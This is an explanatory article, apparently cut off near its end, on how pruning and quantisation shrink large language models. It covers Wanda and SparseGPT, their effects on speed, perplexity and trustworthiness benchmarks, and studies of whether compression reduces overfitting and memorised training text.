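# Pruning large language models: whether it makes them more trustworthy, and what compressed models forget

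## How pruning and quantisation shrink a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Model compression makes the trained network smaller or faster. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network, while quantisation stores every weight with less precision. People compress models because large ones need expensive hardware. A model with 175 billion weights fills at least 320 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and needs five 80-gigabyte graphics processors to run, according to *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023). Compression often changes average test scores only a little, but researchers disagree about whether the compressed model is as trustworthy as the original.

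### The parts of the network

The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its input numbers, called features, by a weight and adds up the results. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer as a set of neurons working on the same input, followed by a non-linear function. Without that function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear step. In matrix form, the linear part of a layer is y = Wx + b. Each row of W holds the weights of one output neuron, each column holds those that act on one input feature, and b is a constant offset.

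Most language models are transformers, which stack dozens of similar blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, whose neurons process each token separately. Both consist mainly of weight matrices. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that these matrices hold around 99% of the parameters in Meta's LLaMA models. Pruning methods therefore usually work on these matrices and leave the input and output vocabulary tables unchanged.

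### Forms of compression

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights. At 50% sparsity, half the weights are zero, scattered through each matrix. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as neurons, attention heads or layers, and leaves an ordinary, smaller network. It tends to do more damage than unstructured pruning for the same number of weights removed. Frantar and Alistarh note that current methods easily remove 90% of the individual weights in ResNet50, an image classifier, but that removing more than half in whole columns without loss is difficult, even with long retraining.

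The 2:4 pattern is a compromise between unstructured and structured pruning. In every group of four neighbouring weights, two must be zero. Nvidia's graphics processors since the Ampere generation can skip multiplications by zeros arranged in this pattern. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports nearly twice the speed on large matrix products.

Quantisation keeps every weight but rounds it to the nearest value on a coarse grid, which has 16 points in a 4-bit format. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, store weights in 4 bits and do the arithmetic in 16. SmoothQuant reduces both the weights and the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) to 8 bits. Pruning and quantisation can also be combined. Removing half the weights and storing the rest in 4 bits takes an average of 3 bits per original weight, 2 for the values and 1 for a map of which weights remain. On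 OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, Frantar and Alistarh measured a perplexity of 8.29 for this combination and 8.68 for 3-bit quantisation alone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

Distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Developers often use a pruned copy of the teacher as the student because it needs less training, as in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a compressed model for Polish. This makes it hard to isolate the effects of pruning in distilled models, because a change in behaviour may come from the new training data and objectives. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves distillation out of its evaluation for this reason.

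### What saves memory and what saves time

The share of weights removed does not reliably predict the saving. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) measured several compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights. The "Minitron" rows describe student models distilled from a half-size pruned copy, and their compression times are estimates.

| Version | Tokens per second | Latency (ms) | GPU memory (GB) | Size on disk (GB) | Time to compress |
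|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (original) | 41,498 | 955 | 20.39 | 14.96 | – |
| Wanda, 50% unstructured | 42,337 | 938 | 20.39 | 14.96 | 41 seconds |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 71,194 | 588 | 20.39 | 14.96 | 41 seconds |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 72,531 | 590 | 20.39 | 14.96 | about 4 minutes |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 41,562 | 730 | 10.53 | 5.40 | 10 minutes |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 38,150 | 661 | 10.53 | 5.40 | 17 minutes |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 55,109 | 717 | 20.30 | 8.50 | 14 minutes |
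| Minitron, fewer neurons | 68,595 | 664 | 13.67 | 8.50 | 120 hours |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 78,606 | 548 | 13.73 | 8.46 | 140 hours |

Unstructured pruning removed half the weights but made the model only about 2% faster. It saved no memory, because a zero takes up as much space as any other number in the ordinary file format. Pruning in the 2:4 pattern raised throughput by over 70%, but it also left memory unchanged in this set-up. Quantising to 4 bits is much better for saving memory, since it cut the file to 36% of its original size and working memory to about half.

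Frantar and Alistarh used software written for sparse networks to run a small OPT model with 50% unstructured sparsity on an 18-core Intel processor, where it ran 1.82 times as fast as the dense model. For 2:4 sparsity, Sun and colleagues found a speedup of about 1.6 times on single layers but only 1.24 times for the whole LLaMA-7B model, because running a model involves more than multiplying weight matrices. Tasou and colleagues judge that production systems still don't use most of sparsity's potential.

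### Three rules for choosing the weights

A pruning rule gives each weight a score for importance and sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. The oldest rule in common use is magnitude pruning, in which the score is the absolute value of the weight:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ|

Here i is the index of the output neuron and j is the index of the input feature. The rule needs no data. It assumes that the input features have similar magnitudes, so that a small weight makes a small contribution, as *Wanda++* (2025) explains. The rule worked well enough for smaller networks but fails badly in large language models. On OPT-175B, Frantar and Alistarh could remove about 10% of the weights this way before accuracy suffered, and at 50% sparsity the perplexity rose from 8.35 to around 43,000.

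How much a weight matters depends on its input as well as its own size. Once transformers reach roughly six billion parameters, a few features grow about 100 times larger than the rest, and the model's predictions depend on them. A small weight on one of these features can matter more than a large weight on a feature that is almost always zero.

**Wanda**, the method of Sun and colleagues, corrects for this by multiplying the size of the weight by the size of its input:

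Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

The second factor is the norm of feature j, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values across all tokens in a sample called the calibration text. Sun and colleagues use 128 passages from C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. A different sample would give different norms and could change which weights are kept. The procedure runs through the network once. At each layer it computes the norms, scores the weights, and zeroes the lowest-scoring half of each row. The next layer receives its input from the pruned layer, so its norms reflect the earlier deletions.

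If weights are ranked across a whole layer rather than within each row, some output neurons can lose nearly all their inputs while others lose few. On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, switching from layer-wide to row-by-row ranking improved Wanda's perplexity from 7.95 to 7.26 and magnitude pruning's from 17.29 to 13.41. Sun and colleagues found no such benefit in image classifiers. Later variants refine Wanda's score. *Wanda++*, for example, adds gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in a weight.

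**SparseGPT** treats each layer as a reconstruction problem. It looks for a sparse matrix Ŵ whose outputs on the calibration text stay as close as possible to those of the original W:

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖²

This leaves two things to decide, which weights to delete and what values to give the survivors. Solving for both at once is computationally out of reach for large layers, so SparseGPT uses an approximation with a long history. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues proposed Optimal Brain Damage, which estimates from second derivatives how much the training error would rise if a given weight vanished, and treats every weight in isolation. Optimal Brain Surgeon, from 1993, adds the interactions between weights. It can therefore also work out how the remaining weights should shift to make up for a deletion. For a weight wₘ the two formulas are:

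error from deleting it: εₘ = wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

correction to the others: δₘ = −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) · (column m of H⁻¹)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which for the reconstruction problem is XXᵀ + λI. Each entry of XXᵀ measures how strongly two features occur together in the calibration text, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. If other features can nearly reproduce feature m, the term [H⁻¹]ₘₘ is large and the error from removing feature m's weight is small, because the other features' weights can be adjusted to compensate.

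The exact method would need a separate matrix inversion for every row, since each row loses different weights. SparseGPT avoids this by working through the columns from left to right. In each column it deletes the chosen weights, adjusts the later columns to compensate, and doesn't change that column again. This lets all rows share one sequence of inverse matrices. The method chooses which weights to delete one block of columns at a time, with 128 columns in a block, or four for a 2:4 pattern. It prunes a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on a single graphics processor. In a test on a smaller OPT model, its reconstruction error averaged about 20% above that of the exact solution.

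Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT and Wanda are closely related. If λ is zero and interactions between different features are ignored, the SparseGPT score is the square of the Wanda score, so both rank the weights in the same order. Their results are also similar at 50% sparsity, where LLaMA-7B's perplexity rises from 5.68 to 7.22 with SparseGPT and 7.26 with Wanda, compared with 17.29 with magnitude pruning. The stricter 2:4 pattern raises perplexity further, to 11.00 with SparseGPT, 11.53 with Wanda and 42.13 with magnitude pruning. Wanda takes about half a second to compute its scores for this model, while SparseGPT takes more than three minutes.

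On some tests, very large models can seem to lose nothing from pruning. Frantar and Alistarh found that removing half of OPT-175B's weights improved its perplexity (lower is better) from 8.35 to 8.21 on one test text, but made it slightly worse on two others.

### A worked example

This example uses one neuron with four inputs, A to D. The numbers are invented, and the norms are in arbitrary units because only their proportions affect the ranking.

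| Input feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Norm on the calibration text | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Magnitude score | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wanda score | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

A 2:4 pattern requires deleting two of the four weights. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights on C and D. Wanda deletes the weights on A and D. It deletes the weight on A, even though it is the largest of the four, because feature A is almost absent from the calibration text.

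Wanda's choice is better on that text. If the features are uncorrelated, the total squared error equals the sum of the squared Wanda scores of the deleted weights. The error is 0.08² + 0.15² = 0.029 for Wanda's choice and 0.40² + 0.15² = 0.183 for the magnitude rule's, about six times as much.

Suppose A is 0 and the other three features are 0.5. The dense neuron gives 0.15 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.10 and the Wanda-pruned one gives 0.05, which is a small difference. On a rare input where A is 3 and the others are still 0.5, the dense neuron gives 2.40 + 0.15 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 2.50. The pruned neuron still gives 0.05, a loss of 98% that nothing in the calibration text would have revealed. Magnitude pruning, though worse on average, would have given 2.55 here.

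SparseGPT's corrections to the remaining weights do not necessarily help on rare inputs. Suppose that A always equals a tenth of B in the calibration text. SparseGPT can then delete the weight on A and raise the weight on B from 0.30 to 0.38 without changing the neuron's output on that text. On the rare input, where A is six times B, the corrected neuron outputs 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09 instead of 2.50.

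Because the calibration text is long, the imbalance is larger than in the toy example. Frantar and Alistarh use 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens. A feature with a value of 0.5 on every token has a norm of 256. A feature that reaches 3 on one token and is zero on the rest has a norm of 3, so its weight would have to be about 85 times larger to get the same Wanda score. Only experiments can show how often a real network depends on such a weight for something important, and one neuron among thousands may be redundant.

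### What trustworthiness covers

Perplexity and average accuracy are poor measures of whether people can rely on a model. In *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues reviewed 600 papers and identified eight dimensions of trustworthiness (this Sun is not the author of Wanda). Their benchmark covers six of them and omits transparency and accountability, which are hard to benchmark, according to the project's website.

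| Dimension | What the benchmark tests |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Misinformation, hallucination, giving in to the user's opinions, correcting false premises |
| Safety | Resistance to prompts designed to defeat safeguards, toxic text, refusal of harmful requests, needless refusal of harmless ones |
| Fairness | Stereotypes, unequal treatment such as different predicted salaries, taking sides on matters of preference |
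| Robustness | Ordinary noise in the input, and inputs unlike the training data |
| Privacy | Handling of sensitive requests, and leakage of personal data from the training text |
| Machine ethics | Moral judgement, choice of action, awareness of the model's own role and of other people's feelings |

Later work has reused the same six, including *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) and the compression study by von Rad and colleagues. Von Rad and colleagues report retention, which is the compressed model's score divided by the dense model's score on the same test. A model with 100% retention is therefore as trustworthy as it was before compression, but its score may still be low.

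People use the word "hallucination" for two different failures. The first is an unfaithful output, which the document in the prompt does not support. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that summarised a news article about the "Bolton-born" boxer Amir Khan and wrote that he was born in Boston. The second is a factual error, a statement that is false about the world, which usually arises when a model answers from facts stored in its weights.

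The Boston summary is both, but one can occur without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a prompt whose text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. A model that answers 1998 is factually correct but unfaithful to the text. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake.

Papers define hallucination differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls an output "intrinsic" if it contradicts the supplied text and "extrinsic" if the text can neither support nor refute it. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, measure extrinsic hallucination against the training data and do not count factual error as hallucination. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. *How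 Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition determines what a benchmark measures.

When evaluating a compressed model, it is useful to distinguish knowledge stored in the weights from information given in the prompt. Pruning could damage a model's recall but leave intact its ability to copy from a document in the prompt. A single hallucination score can hide this difference. *TrustLLM* combines question answering, dialogue and summarisation in one hallucination score, which mixes failures of recall with failures to copy accurately from the prompt.

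Chrysostomou and colleagues report that pruned models hallucinate less than their dense originals when summarising documents, and suggest that pruning makes a model depend more on the source text. Ning and colleagues, however, tested more than 35 compressed versions of six models and argue that broad abilities often persist while fine-grained and context-dependent abilities become fragile. So does performance on the long tail, the many facts and inputs that each appear rarely in the training data. They argue that task scores alone do not reveal these losses.

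## Whether removing parameters reduces overfitting and memorised text

A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples, such as labelling errors, that worsen its performance on new examples, known as generalisation. A language model can also memorise passages of its training text and repeat them word for word, which may expose private or copyrighted material. Pruning might reduce both problems, because a network with fewer weights has less room to store such details and passages. The evidence on overfitting comes mostly from image classifiers and only partly applies to language models.

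### The classical argument

Deleting weights from a network should leave it less able to fit noise, by the same reasoning that applies to fitting curves. A straight line has only two free parameters, so it cannot pass through ten scattered points and instead follows their general trend. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through all ten exactly, including their measurement errors, and may swing wildly between the points.

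Reducing overfitting was one of the original reasons for pruning. *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, lists better generalisation first among the improvements expected from removing unimportant weights. Hassibi and Stork gave the same aim for Optimal Brain Surgeon. Hassibi, Stork and colleagues later argued that if two models perform equally well on the training data, the one with fewer parameters should do better on test data. This argument doesn't cover a pruned model that has become worse on its training data.

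Researchers often find that moderate pruning improves a network's accuracy. This is hard to explain for modern networks, many of which are large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly. Among networks of this size, the bigger ones often generalise better, so pruning them should do harm.

### Extra training and smaller size

In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of this improvement in image classifiers. The procedure they studied trains a network to completion, removes the smallest weights, returns the learning rate (the size of each training step) to an earlier value and trains again. It repeats this until the network is sparse enough. A very sparse network has therefore had many times the usual amount of training, so either the deletions or the extra training could explain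 its better accuracy.

To separate the two, Jin and colleagues ran the same long training schedule without deleting any weights. They also trained a series of narrower dense networks for the normal time, each 80% as wide as the one before. They ran these experiments both with ordinary labels and with some of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones.

| Compared with the best pruned network | Original labels | Some labels randomised |
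|---|---|---|
| Long training, no weights deleted | As good or better | Worse in 9 of 13 tests |
| Narrower network, normal training | Worse in 4 of 5 tests | Similar, with test error at most 2.1% higher |

With the original labels, the improvement came from the extra training. After long training, an unpruned VGG-16, a network that classifies small photographs, did as well as the pruned version at every sparsity up to 99%.

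Pruning did help when some of the training labels were randomised. Pruning VGG-16 to its best sparsity improved generalisation by 5.2% when 15% of the labels were wrong and by 34.6% when 60% were wrong. The pruned network also learned the wrong labels much less thoroughly than the right ones. Training loss (a measure of error on the training examples) differed between wrongly and correctly labelled images by at most 0.13 in the dense network and by at least 1.38 in the pruned one. The classical argument predicts this effect, but it was clear only with a lot of artificial label noise.

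More pruning does not always help, even when training labels are noisy. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) gave 20%, 40% or 80% of the training images wrong labels, then alternately pruned and retrained their classifiers. Light pruning changed little. Somewhat heavier pruning lowered test accuracy, and the network could still fit the wrong labels. Accuracy improved only at high sparsity, where the network could no longer fit the noise, and collapsed when almost no weights remained. When the researchers restored the deleted weights of a highly sparse network and trained it further, it overfitted severely again.

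### Language models pruned once after training

Wanda and SparseGPT prune a finished language model without retraining it, so the model gets none of the benefit that Jin and colleagues traced to extra training. It may not get the other benefit either. In the image experiments, the network trained on the same data again after each deletion and eventually had too few weights to fit the wrong labels. Without retraining, a language model's predictions can improve only if the deleted weights were, on balance, making them worse.

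It is also unclear how much overfitting there is to remove. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained language models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. They counted a training token as memorised if the model's top prediction for it was correct, and they defined the start of overfitting as the first pass through the data after which perplexity on separate validation text rose. Larger models generally memorised more of the training text before that point. A model can therefore memorise a great deal while its predictions on new text are still improving, so removing memorised text would not necessarily improve those predictions.

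Perplexity on text kept out of the training data is a more direct test. Chrysostomou and colleagues measured it on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for models trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Dense | Wanda, 50% | Wanda, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6.49 | 7.93 | 12.46 |
| Llama-2 13B | 5.71 | 6.94 | 9.58 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.30 | 5.23 | 6.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.32 | 7.26 | 9.85 |
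| OPT-IML 30B | 10.56 | 10.74 | 12.44 |
| Falcon 7B | 19.93 | 38.93 | 85.68 |

Perplexity rose in every case. For Llama-2 7B, it rose by 22% at 50% sparsity and by 92% with the 2:4 pattern. Sun and colleagues also found increases in the base version of that model, which has had no instruction training, from 5.12 to 6.42 at 50% sparsity and to 11.02 with the 2:4 pattern.

Milder pruning sometimes helps slightly. In Sun and colleagues' tests, removing 20% of OPT-13B's weights with Wanda lowered its perplexity from 10.13 to 10.07, but the same pruning left Pythia-12B's almost unchanged, from 8.59 to 8.60. Frantar and Alistarh's gain on OPT-175B was also small and limited to one test text. These changes are far smaller than the gains in image classifiers trained on noisy labels.

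Retraining recovers much of the performance lost to pruning. Sun and colleagues pruned half of LLaMA-7B's weights and trained the rest for up to three days on four graphics processors. Perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98, still worse than the dense model's 5.68. A longer run might have closed the gap.

Higher perplexity doesn't prove that overfitting is unchanged. Overfitting appears as a gap between performance on training text and on new text, and pruning could shrink that gap by making the model worse on both. A model that produced random words would have no gap. Reducing overfitting in this way doesn't make a model more reliable.

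### Why accuracy can depend on memorising

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect that forgetting will reduce a model's accuracy. The theory treats each class of data as a mixture of many groups, a few common and most rare. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, among leaves or against the sky. Some groups will appear exactly once in the training set. If nothing else in the data indicates the right label for a group's only example, a learning algorithm can only memorise the label.

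Whether it helps to memorise the label of a group's only training example depends on how common the group really is. If the group makes up about one in n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples, it will probably turn up again and the label will help. If it is far rarer, the label is almost useless. These two situations can't be distinguished from a single example, so an algorithm that avoids memorising useless oddities will also miss rare cases that matter.

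Feldman defines memorisation of a label by comparing two training runs:

mem = P(correct label for example i, trained with i) − P(correct label for example i, trained without i)

If a model labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time when the photograph was in its training set and 10% of the time when it was not, the score is 0.85. A photograph counts as memorised if its score is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

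The theory also puts a number on the cost of not memorising:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of once-seen training examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of a case, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 possible cases and 50,000 training samples, in which the second most common case is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. τ₁ is then about 0.47/n, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest case, and about 17% of the samples appear only once. If there are ten equally common labels, guessing is wrong nine times in ten, so a model that guesses on these samples adds about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, to its error. The best possible error is about 15%.

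A model does not always need to memorise wrong labels. If a mislabelled photograph belongs to a common group, the model can learn the right label from the other photographs in the group, and learning the wrong one can do harm. This probably explains why pruning helped in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. They changed labels at random throughout the training set, so many of the mislabelled images would have resembled plenty of correctly labelled ones.

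Feldman applies the theory directly to model compression, arguing that any limit on memorisation reduces accuracy and can reduce it more for rarer groups. Part of the evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a model trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained normally. Identifying the test images that a classifier gets wrong only after pruning requires separate experiments.

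A pruning rule has no obvious way to avoid this problem. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, explains that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones look alike when measured only by how strongly each affects the model's prediction on itself. They differ in how they affect predictions on other examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

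Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear whether results from these theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. The theory is also about labels rather than passages of text, and a language model may retain a fact without being able to recite any passage that states it. In principle, pruning could remove the ability to recite the passage but leave the fact.

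### Measuring memorised text

Studies of recitation usually measure extractable memorisation. A researcher gives the model the first k tokens of a passage from the training data and lets it continue by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. The passage counts as extractable if the continuation matches the original exactly.

A badly damaged model reproduces no memorised text, so a fall in extractable text means little without a measure of general ability. Four studies report both. Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (*Pruning as a Defense*, 2025) removed the smallest weights from Pythia models, whose training text is public. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, 2026) switched off whole attention heads. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025) removed parts of weight matrices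 that have little effect on the model's average error. Sasi (*Bits and Memories*, 2026) tested quantisation.

Sasi compares the two kinds of loss with a selectivity ratio:

selectivity = log(share of memorised text kept) / log(dense perplexity ÷ compressed perplexity)

A value of 1 means recitation and general ability fell at the same rate, and a higher value means recitation fell faster. The table gives this value for one model from each study. The studies measured perplexity on different test texts, so perplexities are comparable only within a row.

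| Change to the model | Model | Memorised text kept | Perplexity | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights in each layer removed (Gupta and colleagues) | Pythia-12B | 73% | 7.42 → 8.06 | 3.8 |
| Smallest weights in the whole model removed (Gupta and colleagues) | Pythia-12B | 64% | 7.42 → 8.20 | 4.5 |
| Smallest attention weights removed (Gupta and colleagues) | Pythia-12B | 36% | 7.42 → 10.79 | 2.7 |
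| Selected attention heads removed (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro) | GPT-2-XL | 9% | 10.08 → 9.16 | Perplexity improved |
| Same number of random heads removed (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro) | GPT-2-XL | 6% | 10.08 → 146.82 | 1.1 |
| Low-curvature components removed (Merullo and colleagues) | OLMo-2 7B | 3% | 19.04 → 22.84 | 18.6 |
| 4-bit quantisation (Sasi) | Pythia-1B | 72% | 7.58 → 7.90 | 8.0 |

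Recitation fell faster than general ability in every case except the removal of random heads, where the two fell at almost the same rate. But a selectivity above 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single wrong token spoils an exact match, so a modest general decline can cause a large drop in recitation. If a model gets each token of a memorised passage right with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it will complete a 32-token passage 72% of the time. If the probability falls to 95%, it will complete the passage only 19% of the time.

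When Sasi quantised Pythia-410M to 4 bits, the share of passages the model completed in full fell by nearly three-quarters. But on average it still produced the first 12 of 32 tokens correctly, down from 28, and 12 tokens can be enough to reveal a name or a telephone number.

After 4-bit quantisation, the model with 160 million parameters kept 39% of its memorised text, the one with 410 million kept 27% and the one with one billion kept 72%. Sasi concludes that larger models keep more, but three sizes without a steady trend are weak evidence for that. The result for the largest model is still enough to show that quantisation doesn't reliably remove memorised text.

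Distillation can also reduce memorisation. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled student model memorised 0.07% of its training examples, compared with 0.17% for a fine-tuned baseline. If developers both prune and distil a model, a fall in memorised text may be due to the distillation alone.

### Removing small weights

Gupta and colleagues tested Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters on 5,000 training sequences, using prompts of 50 to 500 tokens. They averaged the results over two sparsity levels, which were 10% and 15% for the smallest model and 35% and 45% for the largest. Every form of pruning lowered the average share of sequences that the model could reproduce.

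Pruning only the attention layers reduced recitation most, and Gupta and colleagues infer that these layers store considerable memorised information. It also harmed general performance most and had the lowest selectivity of their methods for the 12-billion-parameter model. Pruning only the last quarter of the layers was more selective. That model kept 45% of its memorised text while its perplexity rose to 8.33, giving a selectivity of 6.8.

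These results need replication. The models recited few sequences, about 110 out of 5,000 for the largest model before pruning and 80 after layer-by-layer pruning. The baseline is also inconsistent. With 50-token prompts, the unpruned 410-million-parameter model recites 1.5% of sequences in the results for lighter pruning but 0.5% in those for heavier pruning. That difference is as large as many of the effects the study reports.

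The difference in perplexity is even harder to explain. Sun and colleagues also removed the smallest weights from each layer of Pythia-12B, and the model's perplexity rose from 8.59 to 127.76 at 10% sparsity and to about 200,000 at 20%. Gupta and colleagues report 8.13 at 45% sparsity. A different test text could explain a small difference, but hardly one this large. If the model was as damaged as Sun and colleagues' results suggest, the loss of memorised text would be unsurprising and of no practical use.

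### Removing attention heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose which attention heads to remove based on how useful they were for ordinary prediction. They gave every head an on-off switch, froze the model's weights and adjusted the switches over 1,000 steps. The procedure rewarded switching heads off and penalised any increase in error on a sample of Wikipedia text. It removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The number of 32-token passages that the model could reproduce from memory fell from 5,540 to 473, and the model's perplexity on a separate sample of Wikipedia text improved.

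The improvement probably reflects specialisation rather than reduced overfitting, because the procedure selected heads to suit Wikipedia text and then tested the model on more Wikipedia text. A model specialised this way could do worse on other text. A second experiment selected heads with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and again found no loss on the test used for selection. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that these two tests may not reflect abilities such as factual recall or reasoning over long texts.

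The researchers also removed the same number of attention heads at random, five times for each model. For GPT-2-XL, they list identical counts of recited passages in both experiments, even though one removed 729 heads and the other 558. The results for the Pythia models are therefore safer to rely on. In these tests, the procedure removed 396 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B.

| Pythia-2.8B | Perplexity | Recited, 32-token prompt | Recited, 50-token prompt |
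|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 7.56 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Selected heads removed | 7.32 | 2,875 | 4,770 |
| Random heads removed | 18.30 | 4,326 | 4,661 |

Removing random heads suppressed nearly as much recitation as removing the selected ones, and slightly more with the longer prompt. Choosing the heads carefully mainly protected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. This suggests that recitation depends on many heads acting together, so removing almost any large set disrupts it.

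Changes in the model's confidence fit this account. In GPT-2-XL, the average difference between the scores of the two most likely next tokens fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised text but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe this evidence as correlational. The method makes recitation less likely but does not erase what the model has stored. They note that it leaves the underlying weights unchanged and that longer prompts or other ways of sampling might still recover the text.

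### Separating memorised text from reasoning

Merullo and colleagues tried to find the parts of a model's weights that it needs to recite memorised text. They used curvature, which describes how sharply the model's error rises when its weights move in a particular direction. For any one memorised passage, the error rises steeply in a few directions. These differ from passage to passage, so they look almost flat when averaged over a large amount of text, while directions that matter for many texts stay steep.

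The method first runs about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, it records the inputs a and the gradients g, which measure how the error responds to small changes in the outputs. From these it computes two average matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. Their eigenvectors, v for A and u for G, provide a new set of directions in which to write the weights:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

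Each coefficient Cᵢⱼ shows how much of W lies along one pair of directions. The curvature of that pair is approximately λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ are the eigenvalues for uᵢ and vⱼ. The method keeps the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total curvature, sets the other coefficients to zero and converts the result back into an ordinary matrix. Merullo and colleagues did this to two of the feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers of the open model OLMo-2 7B.

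This edit saves no memory, since the new matrix has few zeros. It is still informative about pruning because, apart from scaling and a small constant, A is the matrix SparseGPT uses to estimate the damage from deleting a weight. Both methods discard what matters little on average, so they may discard something that a few inputs depend on heavily.

After the edit, the model reproduced 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages, down from 99.9%, and 16.1% of a separate set of famous quotations. Perplexity rose by 20%, and the damage varied greatly between tasks.

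| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from stored facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that recitation can fall much further than general ability. However, removing the directions used for recitation also reduced the model's performance on stored facts by up to a quarter and in mathematics by up to a third. Performance generally fell most on the rarer kinds of facts, as one would expect from Feldman's theory.

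In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the original model had memorised many sums or calculated with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. The second possibility would mean that low average curvature marks specialised skills as well as memorised data.

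The same method had a different effect on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The edit reduced the share of mislabelled images that the classifier gave their wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share it gave their true labels from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Almost everything the classifier had memorised about the mislabelled images was wrong, and it could often work out their true labels from what it had learned from the correctly labelled ones. A language model that loses the name of a company's chief executive usually can't work it out from anything else it has learned.

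## Which examples pruned models get wrong while accuracy holds

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but fail on different examples. If a pruned network mislabels 500 photographs that it used to label correctly, and correctly labels 500 that it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same, even though the new errors may all involve one kind of photograph. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for the images that pruning affects most. Later studies have reused their method and term for these images, pruning identified exemplars (PIEs).

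### Thirty networks per setting

Networks trained in the same way classify some images differently because each starts from different random weights. Comparing one dense network with one pruned network would mix these chance differences with the effects of pruning, so Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks for every setting and compared the sets. They used ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes; CIFAR-10, which has ten; and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the networks had to recognise blond hair.

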